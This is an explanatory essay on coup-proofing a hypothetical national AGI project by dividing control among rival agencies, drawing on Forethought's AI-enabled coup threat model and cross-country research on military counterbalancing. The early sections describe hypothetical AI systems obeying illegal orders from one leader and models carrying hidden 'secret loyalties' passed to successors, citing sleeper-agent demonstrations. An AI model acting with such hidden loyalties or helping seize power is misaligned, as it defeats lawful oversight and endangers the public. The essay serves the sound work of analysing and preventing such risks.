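# Coup-proofing a national AGI project by dividing control among rival agencies

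## Coup-proofing and the idea of a national AGI project

Coup-proofing is any measure a ruler takes to discourage coup attempts or make them fail. For example, rulers promote relatives, pay officers well, spy on them, and move commanders to new posts before they can build a following. A coup here means an illegal, overt attempt by people inside the state to seize executive power by force or the threat of force. This excludes popular uprisings and foreign invasions, which people outside the state carry out.

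One form of coup-proofing is counterbalancing. The ruler divides armed force among rival organisations with separate chains of command, so that officers who plot in one have to consider how the others would respond. A force that the ruler sets up to balance the regular army, such as a presidential guard or a militarised police, is called a counterweight. A well-known example is Saudi Arabia's National Guard, which recruits heavily from tribes with old ties to the ruling family. It has its own ministry and commanders, while the army answers to the ministry of defence.

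States also divide their armed forces by task so that each force can specialise, which scholars call differentiation rather than counterbalancing. Most states with a coast, for example, keep a navy separate from the army because ships and tanks require different skills, and nobody expects the two forces to fight each other.

Since about 2025, some writers on AI policy have applied the term "coup-proof" to a hypothetical state project to build AI at least as capable as human experts. They fear that whoever commanded such a project could use it to take over the state.

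### What a national AGI project would be

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds human experts in most fields. In a national AGI project, a state would lead the effort to build and operate such AI. It could run its own laboratory or direct private companies to do the work.

Control of such a project depends largely on two assets, the model weights and computing power. The weights are the numbers that an AI system acquires in training and that determine what it can do. They are stored in computer files, so anyone who copies the files and has the machines to run them has the system too. Computing power means the specialised chips, and the data centres that house them, needed to train and run a model. The supply of chips also limits how many copies of a model can run at once.

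Two documents published in 2024 brought the idea of a national AGI project into American policy debate. In June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner expected very advanced AI to decide the military competition with China, and thought no start-up could protect its model weights from foreign spies. He also argued that a public chain of command would be safer than private control, because a chief executive whose laboratory built superintelligence might gain the power to overthrow the US government.

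In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published an annual report whose first recommendation was that Congress fund a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb. The commission envisaged using contractors more than a state laboratory, and it wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The recommendation had not led to a national AGI project by December 2026.

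### Why some researchers fear coups

Aschenbrenner saw state control as protection against a company that had become too powerful. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar think the danger can come from either the state or a company. Their *AI-Enabled Coups*, which the research organisation Forethought published in April 2025, lists the most likely culprits as the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power in which AI systems do work that once needed many human supporters.

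Their argument starts from the fact that rulers depend on other people. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a 2026 post, gives a recent example from South Korea, where several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024, which probably prevented something worse. AI that can replace such people weakens this check. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar name three risk factors.

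The most direct route to a coup is an AI workforce loyal to one leader, which can arise without an open demand for personal loyalty. In one scenario, an army buys robots to replace soldiers during tensions with a rival and has little time to test them. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey presidential orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. In some situations, the robots will then carry out an illegal order. In another scenario, managers at an AI company reject ethical limits on an AI system that works as an engineer, because they think the limits would hurt productivity. The system obeys any instruction that is not illegal, which may include one to tamper with the next AI system.

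Secret loyalty is a hidden disposition of an AI system to serve someone other than its lawful operators. Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects the greatest source of this risk, above foreign spies and government officials. A chief executive who had already replaced the staff with obedient AI could order it to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, and no human employee would need to know. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, and eventually the army might buy one of them. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it, though only as demonstrations. Secret loyalties could be very hard to detect if the developer were far ahead of the people who inspect its work.

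The remaining factor is exclusive access to powerful capabilities, chiefly weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. A small group with such access could design and build autonomous weapons without workers who might alert the public. It could also hack the state's existing military robots. It might not need to capture the whole army, since coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from stepping in. The paper estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of an expert-level system, if each needed no more computation than a human brain. Company heads or officials could ask for exclusive access on security grounds, and that request would sound quite ordinary in a secret government programme.

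These arguments rest on scenarios, because there is no record of AI-enabled coups from which to estimate how likely one is. The 2025 paper says that all three factors depend on AI much more capable than the models of the time. The two kinds of loyalty also matter only once armies and governments use AI in important work, which they have begun to do. According to reports cited in Forethought's 2026 post, Anthropic's model Claude played a part in the American raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and helped with targeting in the fighting with Iran. This is still a long way from an army that obeys one person, but the post also describes the outside checks on such uses as weak. Government contracts often forbid the developer to retain any data, so the company cannot see what its model does, and legislatures often lack the access and technical staff to find out.

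### The advice on centralised projects

Forethought expects a serious risk of a coup even where several companies have similar systems, and a significantly higher risk where a single project is far ahead or alone. It therefore advises governments to avoid centralising AI development unless this is necessary to reduce other risks, and to "coup-proof" any plan for a single central project. The theft of model weights, which worried Aschenbrenner, is the sort of risk that might justify centralising.

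Several of its other recommendations resemble counterbalancing. Governments should buy military AI from more than one provider, no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and developers should share powerful capabilities with several independent parties. But while a ruler who sets up a presidential guard wants protection from the army, Forethought also wants protection from the ruler, because the coups it considers include executive coups, in which the sitting head of government seizes unlawful powers. It concedes that a powerful leader might strip away many of the safeguards while seizing power, but argues that a leader cannot remove some of them alone and that others may prevent a tempting opportunity from arising.

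What a coup-proof project would look like in detail remains unsettled. More than a year after the original advice, the Forethought post still lists a template for one as work that somebody ought to do. The post suggests some parts:

- governing boards on which several interested parties sit;
- oversight that can work with classified material;
- mandatory outside audits;
- sunset clauses, which end the project's powers on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew them;
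- guarantees of access, so that one company does not end up in control of the whole supply of technology.

Planning is urgent because a government would probably design such a project during a crisis, when officials tend to use whatever plan already exists. But the list is only a sketch, and it leaves open which agencies would hold the weights, who could switch the system off, and what would happen if board members disagreed.

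### Who controls advanced AI in the United States

In December 2026, private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the leading American models and hold the weights. The federal government has early access to some models and influence over their release, and it has obtained voluntary promises.

The early access comes from the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026. It directed the Treasury, the Department of War (the Pentagon) and the Department of Homeland Security to design a voluntary scheme with AI developers. Under the scheme, a company can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and the government helps choose those partners. A model is covered if the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals-intelligence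 agency, decides after consulting other officials that its hacking abilities pass a certain threshold. The order states that it creates no authority for compulsory licensing.

It is debatable how voluntary the scheme is in practice. Before it was complete, OpenAI restricted the release of a new model at the administration's request (AsiaOne, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Hours later, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model. The White House finished the framework by its August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models, but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).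 The text was unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and still unpublished on 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*), so outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered. Conner described the arrangement as a "de facto" licensing system.

A second strand began on 29 September, when six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that its heads were the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson. The group also included the vice president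 and the defence and Treasury secretaries.

Responsibilities have since become clearer. Clayton chairs the force. Ferguson is a vice chair, along with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The charter the force adopted on 15 October gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Michael would build the system through which laboratories warn the government of breaches and other incidents, and that Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, would run a working group on the accord.

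In the most recent change, the White House published deadlines for the accord on 3 December. Each of the six companies is to form an internal safety-monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

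The arrangement includes intelligence, defence and consumer-protection officials, but it is closer to differentiation than to divided control. Each agency has its own task, none is known to have a frontier model of its own to resist the others with, and the whole force reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The Pentagon is also represented twice, through the NSA and through Michael. The companies come closer to being rival forces, because they own competing systems and can refuse the government, though doing so hurts them to some degree.

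The argument over nationalising the AI laboratories continued in 2026 and is hard to settle. Supporters say that a few unelected executives should not control a technology of such military importance, and that only a state can protect the model weights from other states. Opponents reply that nationalisation would put several competing systems under one government, and so under one president, while slowing the private research that produced them.

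A divided national project might seem to offer both sides something, since it would be under public control without a single commander. No country has tried one. The available evidence comes from armies, and applying it to AI is an argument by analogy. Division also has drawbacks. Forethought acknowledges that safeguards like the ones it proposes can slow a government's use of AI, and that a democracy also has to survive foreign competition. Anyone writing the missing template would therefore need to establish whether dividing control among rival agencies would protect against a seizure of power, and if so, whom it would protect. They would also need to establish how much it would harm the project's competence and the safety of what it built.

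## How rival security forces make coups fail

Whether dividing control protects a government depends on how coups succeed. Few plotters start with most of the army behind them. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999), a study of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria, describes a successful coup as the rapid seizure of power by a small group, which the rest of the government and the population quickly accept. The plotters recruit some units, use them to take a few important places, persuade the other units to go along, and then try to keep the new government in power. A rival security force can obstruct them at each stage, though it helps much more at some stages than at others.

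### Plotting

In a unified army, senior officers meet all the time, so a plotter can sound out colleagues without arousing suspicion. The commanders of separate forces rarely meet, according to *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, Emily VanMeter's review in The Strategy Bridge of a 2020 book by the political scientist Erica De Bruin. Plotters in the army must therefore either risk approaching the head of the presidential guard or go ahead without knowing what the guard will do. This is the coordination mechanism, one of two explanations of why counterbalancing works.

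Officers who expect a guard to fight will also want more troops on their own side, so they must let more people into the secret. If each unit commander they approach has a 5% chance of informing on them, the chance that nobody informs is about 77% with five commanders and 46% with fifteen. The 5% figure is invented, but Quinlivan makes the same argument without numbers. He expects the problem to be worst for well-trained officers, because they insist on detailed plans and on much more force than the guard has.

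Rulers make plotting a coup more dangerous by having several security agencies watch the army and each other, each reporting directly to the ruler. A ruler who relies on a single agency is vulnerable to that agency. In June 1973, Iraq's only security chief, Nazim Kzar, nearly succeeded in a coup despite poor organisation and little political support. The number of agencies in Iraq grew afterwards.

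A counterweight can also give officers a reason to plot. *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (De Bruin, 2020) describes how President Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana expanded a presidential guard regiment and planned a new militia. Army officers feared that he meant to abolish the army, and in February 1966 they overthrew him. The police commissioner, John Harlley, who took part in the coup, complained in a speech explaining it that the guard had received the most modern weapons while the army went without. Army and police officers staged the coup together, which shows that separate organisations can conspire.

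### First moves

Plotters usually try to seize places that let them run the state, or at least appear to. In Ghana they quickly took the presidential palace, the defence ministry, the radio station and the post office. Nkrumah was on a trip to Vietnam at the time, and the chief of defence staff and other top officers were in Addis Ababa.

Rulers try to keep a counterweight force close to the centres of power that coups target. In Hamilton College's interview *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, De Bruin said that these forces have access to those centres. Generals who join a plot cannot order the palace guards to go home, because the guards answer to someone else. Even if the guards cannot defeat the attackers, delaying them by a few hours shows everyone else that the coup has met resistance.

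### Choosing sides

At this point most of the armed forces have not yet taken part, and their officers have to decide quickly what to do. Singh, in *Seizing Power*, studied this decision using 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others do and so has to guess what that will be. Officers risk prison or execution if they pick the losing side, and they also worry that fighting between units could turn into a civil war. They therefore tend to join the side they expect to win, even if they prefer the other.

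Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, a review of Singh's book, explains that plotters have to convince the military that almost everyone in it supports them and that any resistance is minor. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook. On this view, firepower and popularity don't settle the outcome directly. The main radio station is useful to plotters because officers all over the country hear the same announcement and know that others have heard it too. A sergeant has to start by shooting, but a general can call other commanders to a meeting and give orders, so coups by senior officers succeed more often.

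The same process can work against the plotters. According to a review in War on the Rocks, Boris Yeltsin's supporters spread the story during the 1991 Soviet coup that its leaders were feeble old men whose troops were deserting in large numbers. Much of this was untrue, but the leaders lost confidence that their soldiers would obey. They cancelled an attack on the parliament at the last moment, and the coup soon failed.

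Officers also learn from earlier attempts. *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* presents a formal model in which officers want to join a coup only if others do. Once a regime has survived an attempt, everyone knows that it is relatively strong. Officers may then decide not to rebel, however unhappy they become, because each expects that nobody else will. The model also allows other outcomes, so one failed coup does not guarantee that no more will follow.

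In Singh's terms, a counterweight that opens fire spoils the plotters' bluff, because they can hardly claim the whole military's support while people in the capital can hear a battle. But this does not explain why the members of a guard would fight when they could join the likely winners like everyone else.

### Why a guard would fight

De Bruin's resistance mechanism depends on what rival forces expect to happen after a coup. Over time, a presidential guard or militarised police force develops interests separate from the army's. New rulers from the army have good reason to disband or demote it, because the ousted leader could use it to start a rebellion. They may promise to leave it alone, but nobody can hold them to that promise once they are in power, which political scientists call a commitment problem. Guards who expect to be disbanded or demoted therefore have a reason to resist the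 coup.

De Bruin makes the argument mostly in words, and Jerg Gutmann of the University of Hamburg wrote that he would have appreciated a more game-theoretic treatment. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a guard commander values keeping the guard at 8 and ending up on the losing side at 0. If the commander joins a successful coup but the new rulers still disband the guard, the outcome is worth 2, because the commander avoids punishment but loses the force. The commander thinks the coup has a 70% chance of success.

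| The commander's choice | If the coup succeeds | If the coup fails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join, trusting the new rulers to keep the guard | 8 | 0 | 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 |
| Join, expecting the new rulers to disband it | 2 | 0 | 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 |
| Resist | 0 | 8 | 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 |

Suppose the coup has a 70% chance of success. A commander who trusts the plotters joins them, because the expected payoff is 5.6 for joining and 2.4 for resisting. A commander who expects them to disband the guard resists, even though the coup is likely to succeed, because the expected payoff for joining is then only 1.4. In general, if p is the chance of success, the trusting commander joins when 8p > 8(1 − p), or p > 0.5. The distrustful commander joins only when 2p > 8(1 − p), or p > 0.8.

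The guard may therefore still join a coup that looks nearly certain to win. If the coup has a 90% chance of success, the distrustful commander gets 1.8 from joining and only 0.8 from resisting.

If the guard is sizeable, its commander's decision can change the coup's odds, which the example has so far treated as fixed. If resistance would cut the coup's chance of success to 40%, resisting is worth 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, twice as much as before. The change also affects ordinary army officers, who expect to keep their posts under either government. They do better to join a coup when its chance of success is above 50% and to oppose it when the chance is lower, so a drop from 70% to 40% gives them reason to switch sides. By fighting for its own survival, the guard can therefore win over officers who have no stake in it.

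### The test on sixteen coup attempts

De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, looked for both mechanisms in sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed. She found that counterbalancing defeated coups mainly by giving some soldiers an incentive to resist, and that obstacles to coordination between forces mattered much less.

Sixteen attempts is a small sample, and it excludes conspiracies that collapsed early, including any that failed because separate commands kept plotters from getting together. But if separate commands had this effect, we would expect fewer attempts against rulers who counterbalance, and De Bruin's cross-national data do not show that. VanMeter adds that personal ties to the ruler, or poor information about what other units were doing, might also explain why guards fought, and De Bruin's case studies do not examine these possibilities closely.

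The research also covers only soldiers who try to remove a ruler. *6+1 Questions* (De Bruin 2021) explicitly excludes self-coups, also called executive coups.

### Kenya, Morocco and Panama

De Bruin's book follows the process in detail in Kenya under Daniel arap Moi, Morocco under Hassan II and Panama under Manuel Noriega. According to VanMeter, counterbalancing affected the outcome in all three. Other accounts of coup attempts against these rulers give a somewhat more complicated picture of who saved them.

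The Kenyan attempt began at about 2 a.m. on 1 August 1982, when non-commissioned officers of the air force rebelled. They seized three airbases, the international airport, the post office and the state broadcaster, and went on air at 6.30. Charles Hornsby writes in his history of Kenya that they expected support from the army and from the General Service Unit, a paramilitary police force, but neither joined. In his account, the rebels also loaded two fighter jets with bombs for the headquarters of both forces, but the loaders sabotaged the bombs and the pilots dropped them over forests. The Christian Science Monitor's *Kenya clears up after failed coup by Air Force* reported that week, however, that planes had hit the police unit's headquarters and killed people there.

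Loyal troops retook the radio station at about 9.30 and announced that the rebels had lost, which Horsby says ended the "bandwagon effect". This fits Singh's theory well. The counterattack fits De Bruin's theory less well, because the deputy army commander and other senior officers led it, and a CIA assessment credited the army with putting down the revolt. Regular soldiers, whom the rebels had hoped to win over, did much of the fighting. The General Service Unit helped at least by refusing to join the rebels.

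In Morocco, about a thousand soldiers from a cadet school stormed the king's seaside palace at Skhirat during his birthday party on 10 July 1971. They killed 92 people, including the Belgian ambassador. According to ADST, which publishes American diplomats' recollections, other rebels fought for the radio, the army headquarters and the interior ministry in the capital, Rabat. The rebels announced on the radio that the king was dead and Morocco was a republic. Both claims were false, but they might have persuaded other units to join them. Forces under General Mohamed Oufkir, the interior minister, kept control, and the king survived.

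Oufkir's ministry gave him a base outside the army. The CIA's *National Intelligence Survey 48; Morocco; Armed Forces* counted 49,000 soldiers in the army and 8,500 men in two paramilitary organisations, one of which belonged to the national police. A force much smaller than the army can therefore be useful in a coup. But it may not stay loyal. In August 1972 Oufkir led a coup attempt of his own, which failed.

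Panama's coup attempt on 3 October 1989 failed because the rebels misjudged one battalion. Major Moisés Giroldi's company had fewer than 200 lightly armed soldiers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Insurrection in Panama*, but the whole army had only about 6,000. The rebels captured the military headquarters and Noriega. At 11.30 a.m. they broadcast that Noriega and six colonels had retired, and called on other units to join them. According to Time's *Who Lost Noriega*, they had counted on Major Francisco Olechea, who commanded the elite Battalion 2000, to stay neutral, but he brought his troops to rescue Noriega.

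The Los Angeles Times' *Noriega Not in His Office, Coup Plotters Discovered* reported that Battalion 2000 came from a base 25 miles to the east and another loyal unit, the Machos de Monte, from Rio Hato, 55 miles to the west. ARSOF History's *Rangers in Just Cause* adds that units from Rio Hato flew to the city. After six hours of heavy fighting, Noriega persuaded Giroldi to surrender, according to UCDP's *Panama*. Battalion 2000 was only loosely a counterweight, since Panama had set it up to guard the canal and it belonged to the same small army as the rebels. But it had armour, which Giroldi's lightly armed company could not match, and its troops surrounded the headquarters within a few hours of the first shots.

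### How Saudi Arabia combines its safeguards

Quinlivan describes a Saudi system in which family ties, rival forces and overlapping agencies support one another, and the monarchy has never relied on one guard regiment.

He estimates that the ruling family made up only 0.2% of the population, far too few to fill an army but enough to fill the posts from which someone could start or stop a coup. Ibn Saud, the kingdom's founder, widened the circle of allies by marriage, including to relatives of defeated opponents, which also helped him watch them. The National Guard widens it further. Its tribes stood by Ibn Saud when some of his own fighters revolted in 1929, and the Guard passes state subsidies on to them, so they have much to lose if the family falls.

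Saudi Arabia arranges its bases to guard against a coup. In the 1970s the government moved the regular army to new military cities near the borders and put National Guard garrisons in Jeddah, Riyadh and Ha'il, so that soldiers marching on the capital would meet the Guard on the way. By 1998 the Guard had eight brigades to the army's nine, though only the army had armoured brigades. The air force restricted how far pilots could fly by limiting their fuel for training flights.

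Internal security is divided in the same way. The interior ministry runs the regular police, the secret police and a counterterrorist force. The Guard has its own internal security troops, and the religious police are independent of both. Quinlivan compares such an arrangement to a market with several sellers and one demanding buyer. The leaders of each agency know that if it grows lazy or disloyal, the ruler can turn to another.

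Quinlivan's main evidence that all this prevents coups is the regime's long survival. That is weak evidence, because oil money might have kept the family in power anyway, and he counts money among the elements of coup-proofing. De Bruin makes a similar objection to much of the earlier research, which looked at rulers who counterbalanced and survived without comparing them with those who counterbalanced and fell.

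Quinlivan describes how rival forces checked one another in Syria. President Hafez al-Asad had created the Defence Companies to protect himself from the army, and put his brother Rifaat in command. When Asad fell ill in late 1983, he began to suspect that Rifaat wanted to replace him. Rifaat's four brigades were the largest force in Damascus, so Asad brought in the Special Forces and part of an armoured division to reinforce the Republican Guard. The two sides faced each other for weeks in early 1984, until Rifaat backed down in a personal meeting with his brother. Asad could resist the counterweight that had become a threat to him only because he had others.

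### What a counterweight needs

These cases suggest four conditions, which any attempt to copy the mechanism elsewhere, including in an AI project, would have to meet.

Quinlivan argues that a counterweight force should report to the ruler through a chain of command outside the defence ministry. Otherwise, plotters who control the ministry can send the force away or tell it to stand down.

Quinlivan thinks a rival force must also be able to fight disloyal troops near the palace and other critical points, and that its members must believe they can. In his view, it need not be as large as the army or able to win a civil war. He prefers a force with the same kinds of weapons as the army, because regular officers will then take it seriously, and he doubts that paramilitary police can counterbalance an army that has heavy weapons. De Bruin, however, counts militarised police as counterweights.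 The Moroccan case gives her view some support, although the attackers there were mostly cadets.

Members of a rival force need a stake in the current government's survival. Guards who expect to keep their jobs under any government will join the likely winner, as other officers do. Separate uniforms and headquarters do not by themselves give guards that stake, and Oufkir's career suggests that a commander's interests can change within about a year.

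Finally, a counterweight needs time to react. The rebels in Kenya and Panama gave loyal troops hours to retake what they had lost. If plotters can finish before anyone else moves, the coup looks almost certain to succeed by the time the guard has to choose, and in the payoff example even a commander who expects to lose the guard then joins. De Bruin notes that plotters who coordinate thoroughly in advance may be able to announce that they have taken power without visibly moving troops.

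## What cross-country data show about coup attempts and outcomes

A case study can show how a guard defeated one coup. To learn whether rulers with guards usually do better than rulers without them, political scientists compare many countries over several decades. They study separately how often plotters attempt coups and how often the attempts succeed, because a guard that fails to deter a coup may still defeat it.

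Many of these researchers use a list of coups by Powell and Thyne (2011), who merged fourteen older datasets and checked each event against one definition. Using this list, Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D'État*, counted 465 attempts since 1950, about half of them successful. An attempt usually counts as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Researchers agree much less on how to measure counterbalancing, which probably explains some of their conflicting results.

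### Measuring how divided a state's forces are

The simplest measure is the number of counterweights a state has. De Bruin counts security forces outside the regular military's chain of command, so a state with a presidential guard and a militarised police force has two. This measure treats a guard of 500 the same as one of 50,000. Other researchers record whether a state has any paramilitary forces, or what share of its armed personnel belongs to them.

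Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt introduced the effective number, which takes account of both the number of forces and their size. They borrowed the formula from research on party systems, where it shows how many parties really compete in a country with a few large parties and many tiny ones. Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster, in *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer-Group Effects*, explain the procedure. The researcher lists every organisation in a country that could fight on the ground, finds out how many regulars and active reservists each one has, and works out its share of the total. The effective number is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

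effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

An army of 80,000 and a guard of 20,000 have shares of 0.8 and 0.2. The squares of these shares, 0.64 and 0.04, add up to 0.68, so the effective number of forces is 1 divided by 0.68, or about 1.47. Two forces of equal size have shares of 0.5 each, so the squares add up to 0.5 and the effective number is exactly 2.

Some invented forces show how far the measures can diverge:

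| Forces | Counterweights | Paramilitary share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army of 100,000 | 0 | 0% | 1.00 |
| Army of 95,000, guard of 5,000 | 1 | 5% | 1.10 |
| Army of 80,000, guard of 20,000 | 1 | 20% | 1.47 |
| Army of 80,000, four forces of 5,000 | 4 | 20% | 1.54 |
| Army of 50,000, guard of 50,000 | 1 | 50% | 2.00 |

A small guard hardly changes the effective number of forces, although it may be the force that holds the palace. Morocco, with an army of 49,000 and two paramilitary organisations totalling 8,500 men, has an effective number of only about 1.35. Saudi Arabia's figure for 1998 is almost exactly 2 if one counts brigades instead of soldiers and includes only the army and the National Guard.

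The effective number also leaves out who commands each force and where it is stationed, so two ground forces under the same ministry raise it as much as two that report to different people. Böhmelt and his co-authors accept that some of the division they measure may be differentiation rather than counterbalancing. The personnel figures come from *The Military Balance*, a yearbook whose reliability some scholars question.

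### Coup attempts

Belkin and Schofer (2003) helped start this line of research by distinguishing the lasting conditions that make a country prone to coups, the events that trigger one, and the steps a ruler takes to prevent one, which earlier writers had often mixed together. They used a logit model to estimate the probability of a coup from 4,250 observations of 144 countries between 1960 and 2000. Their index of lasting conditions predicted coups, and chance alone would produce a result as strong less than 1% of the time. They did not include counterbalancing as a cause in this model, so it could not show whether rival forces help prevent coups.

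Powell (2012), in *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, used a global sample for 1961 to 2000 and concluded that counterbalancing deters coups, as does giving the military more resources. But the finding on counterbalancing depends on how it is measured. According to Jin (2024), in *Coup-proofing: latent concept and measurement*, Powell found significantly fewer attempts in states with paramilitary forces, but no significant relationship between attempts and the effective number of military organizations.

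Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, suspected that Powell had missed a curve. They expected the risk of an attempt to fall as a state moves from one force towards two equally strong ones, and to rise again if the state divides its forces further. Their reasoning draws on theories of collective action and polarisation. Data for 1975 to 1999 supported this U-shape for attempts. (Jin's summary of the study has the risk rising on both sides of the turning point, which cannot be right.)

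If the curve is real, a ruler with two well-matched forces should not add a third. Hafez al-Asad needed more than two in 1984 to contain his brother's Defence Companies, but the curve is an average over many countries, so a single case cannot refute it.

Gassebner and his co-authors examined how much results like these depend on a researcher's choices. In 42 earlier studies, they found hardly any agreement on which other factors to hold constant. Even income per person, the most common, appeared in fewer than 80% of the studies. A researcher can therefore pick a combination of factors that makes a favoured theory look well supported.

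They used extreme bounds analysis, which tests a factor by running a regression many times with different sets of other factors. Their monthly data covered 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. Each regression included the factor under test, seven standard factors, such as economic growth and the time since the last coup, and up to three more from a pool of several dozen. They tested 66 factors this way, running more than three million regressions. They called a factor robust if, on average, more than 90% of the estimated probability distribution for its effect lay on one side of zero.

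Counterbalancing, measured by the effective number, was a very poor predictor of coup attempts. In models that allowed for differences between world regions, it was significant at the 5% level in only 1.11% of 32,564 regressions. On either side of zero, the distribution of its estimated effect was split almost evenly, with 50.6% on one side, the lowest figure for any factor in those models. On average, raising the effective number by one changed the chance of an attempt in a given month by about 0.001 percentage points. An earlier coup in the same country, by comparison, was associated with an increase of 1.3 points.

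In other models, which compared each country only with itself over time, the effective number was significant in 25.5% of regressions, but the share on one side of zero rose only to 62%, far below the threshold. Slow growth, government crises and insecure property rights were much better predictors in both kinds of model.

Gassebner and colleagues warn that a factor can fail this test and still matter. They also tested each factor only in a linear or logarithmic form. If the risk falls until there are two forces and rises beyond that, a straight line fitted to the data can be nearly flat. Their result therefore counts against the idea that more division always means fewer attempts, but it does not refute Böhmelt and Pilster's curve.

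De Bruin assembled new data on the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years and, like Gassebner and his co-authors, found that rulers who counterbalance do not face fewer coup attempts. The agreement carries some weight because the two studies measured counterbalancing differently. De Bruin counted forces outside military command, whereas Gassebner and his co-authors used the effective number of forces.

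The table lists these results with two more from Gassebner and colleagues' survey of the literature. Bell and Sudduth (2015) studied coups during civil wars, and Houle (2016) studied the effect of economic inequality.

| Study | Data | Measure | Link with coup attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell (2012) | 4,695 observations, 1961–2000 | Effective number | None clear |
| Powell (2012) | The same | Paramilitary forces | Fewer attempts |
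| Bell and Sudduth | 7,325 observations from 193 countries, 1950–2011 | Both of these | Fewer attempts |
| Böhmelt and Pilster | 3,060 observations, 1975–1999 | Effective number | Fewest at about two equal forces |
| Houle | 5,004 observations from 128 countries, 1960–2008 | Effective number | None clear |
| Gassebner and colleagues | 164 countries by month, 1952–2011 | Effective number | None robust |
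| De Bruin | 110 countries over fifty years | Forces outside military command | No fewer attempts |

Paramilitary forces appear better at deterring coup attempts, but only two of the studies examined them. The four older studies that used the effective number reached three different conclusions. Overall, the evidence that counterbalancing deters coup attempts is weak, and any effect is probably small or limited to certain arrangements of forces.

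Because of this inconsistency, Jin combines several indicators instead of relying on one. Jin treats the extent of coup-proofing as something researchers cannot observe directly but can infer, much as examiners infer ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. The evidence includes the number of security forces, civilian control of ministries such as interior and defence, purges of officers, and cuts in military spending. A statistical model estimates how much weight to give each indicator and how uncertain each score is. Jin calculated scores for 76 countries between 1965 and 2005 and found that the scores varied considerably between types of regime and over time.

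This combined score is a reasonable measure of how well protected a ruler is overall. It is less useful for judging counterbalancing, because a high score may come mostly from purges or civilian ministers. Readers still need the separate indicators to see what rival forces achieve on their own.

### Whether attempts succeed

De Bruin's main positive finding is that coups against rulers who counterbalance are less likely to succeed. In an interview with Hamilton College, she said that counterbalancing makes coups harder to carry out but does not stop soldiers from trying. This fits her explanation that rival forces defeat coups by resisting them, because that resistance starts only after the plotters have acted.

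Other research partly supports her. According to Jin, Powell found lower success rates in states with paramilitary forces, but no significant effect of the effective number. Böhmelt and Pilster expected success to follow the same U-shape as attempts, but did not find it. Researchers are divided in a similar way over attempts. Those who look for separate security forces find an effect on success, while those who use the effective number don't.

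One plausible reason is that a force's place in the chain of command matters more than its size. A guard with 5% of the state's soldiers barely changes the effective number, but it can still hold a palace for several hours. Gutmann said his own research had left him "unimpressed" with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. He wanted De Bruin to compare the old and new measures directly to see how her results on coup success would change.

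Military strength probably does not explain De Bruin's result. It might also distort the comparison if it both made coups more likely to succeed and affected how much the ruler counterbalanced, but VanMeter reports that De Bruin found only weak correlations between military strength and either coup success or counterbalancing.

A harder problem is that researchers see outcomes only for coups that somebody attempts. Suppose plotters attempt ten coups, five well prepared and five hasty. Four of the well-prepared coups and one of the hasty ones succeed, a success rate of 50%. Then a new guard angers the army and provokes five more hasty attempts, one of which succeeds. The rate falls to 40%, with six successes in fifteen attempts. The guard appears to have made coups harder, but it has left the ruler worse off, with six successful coups instead of five.

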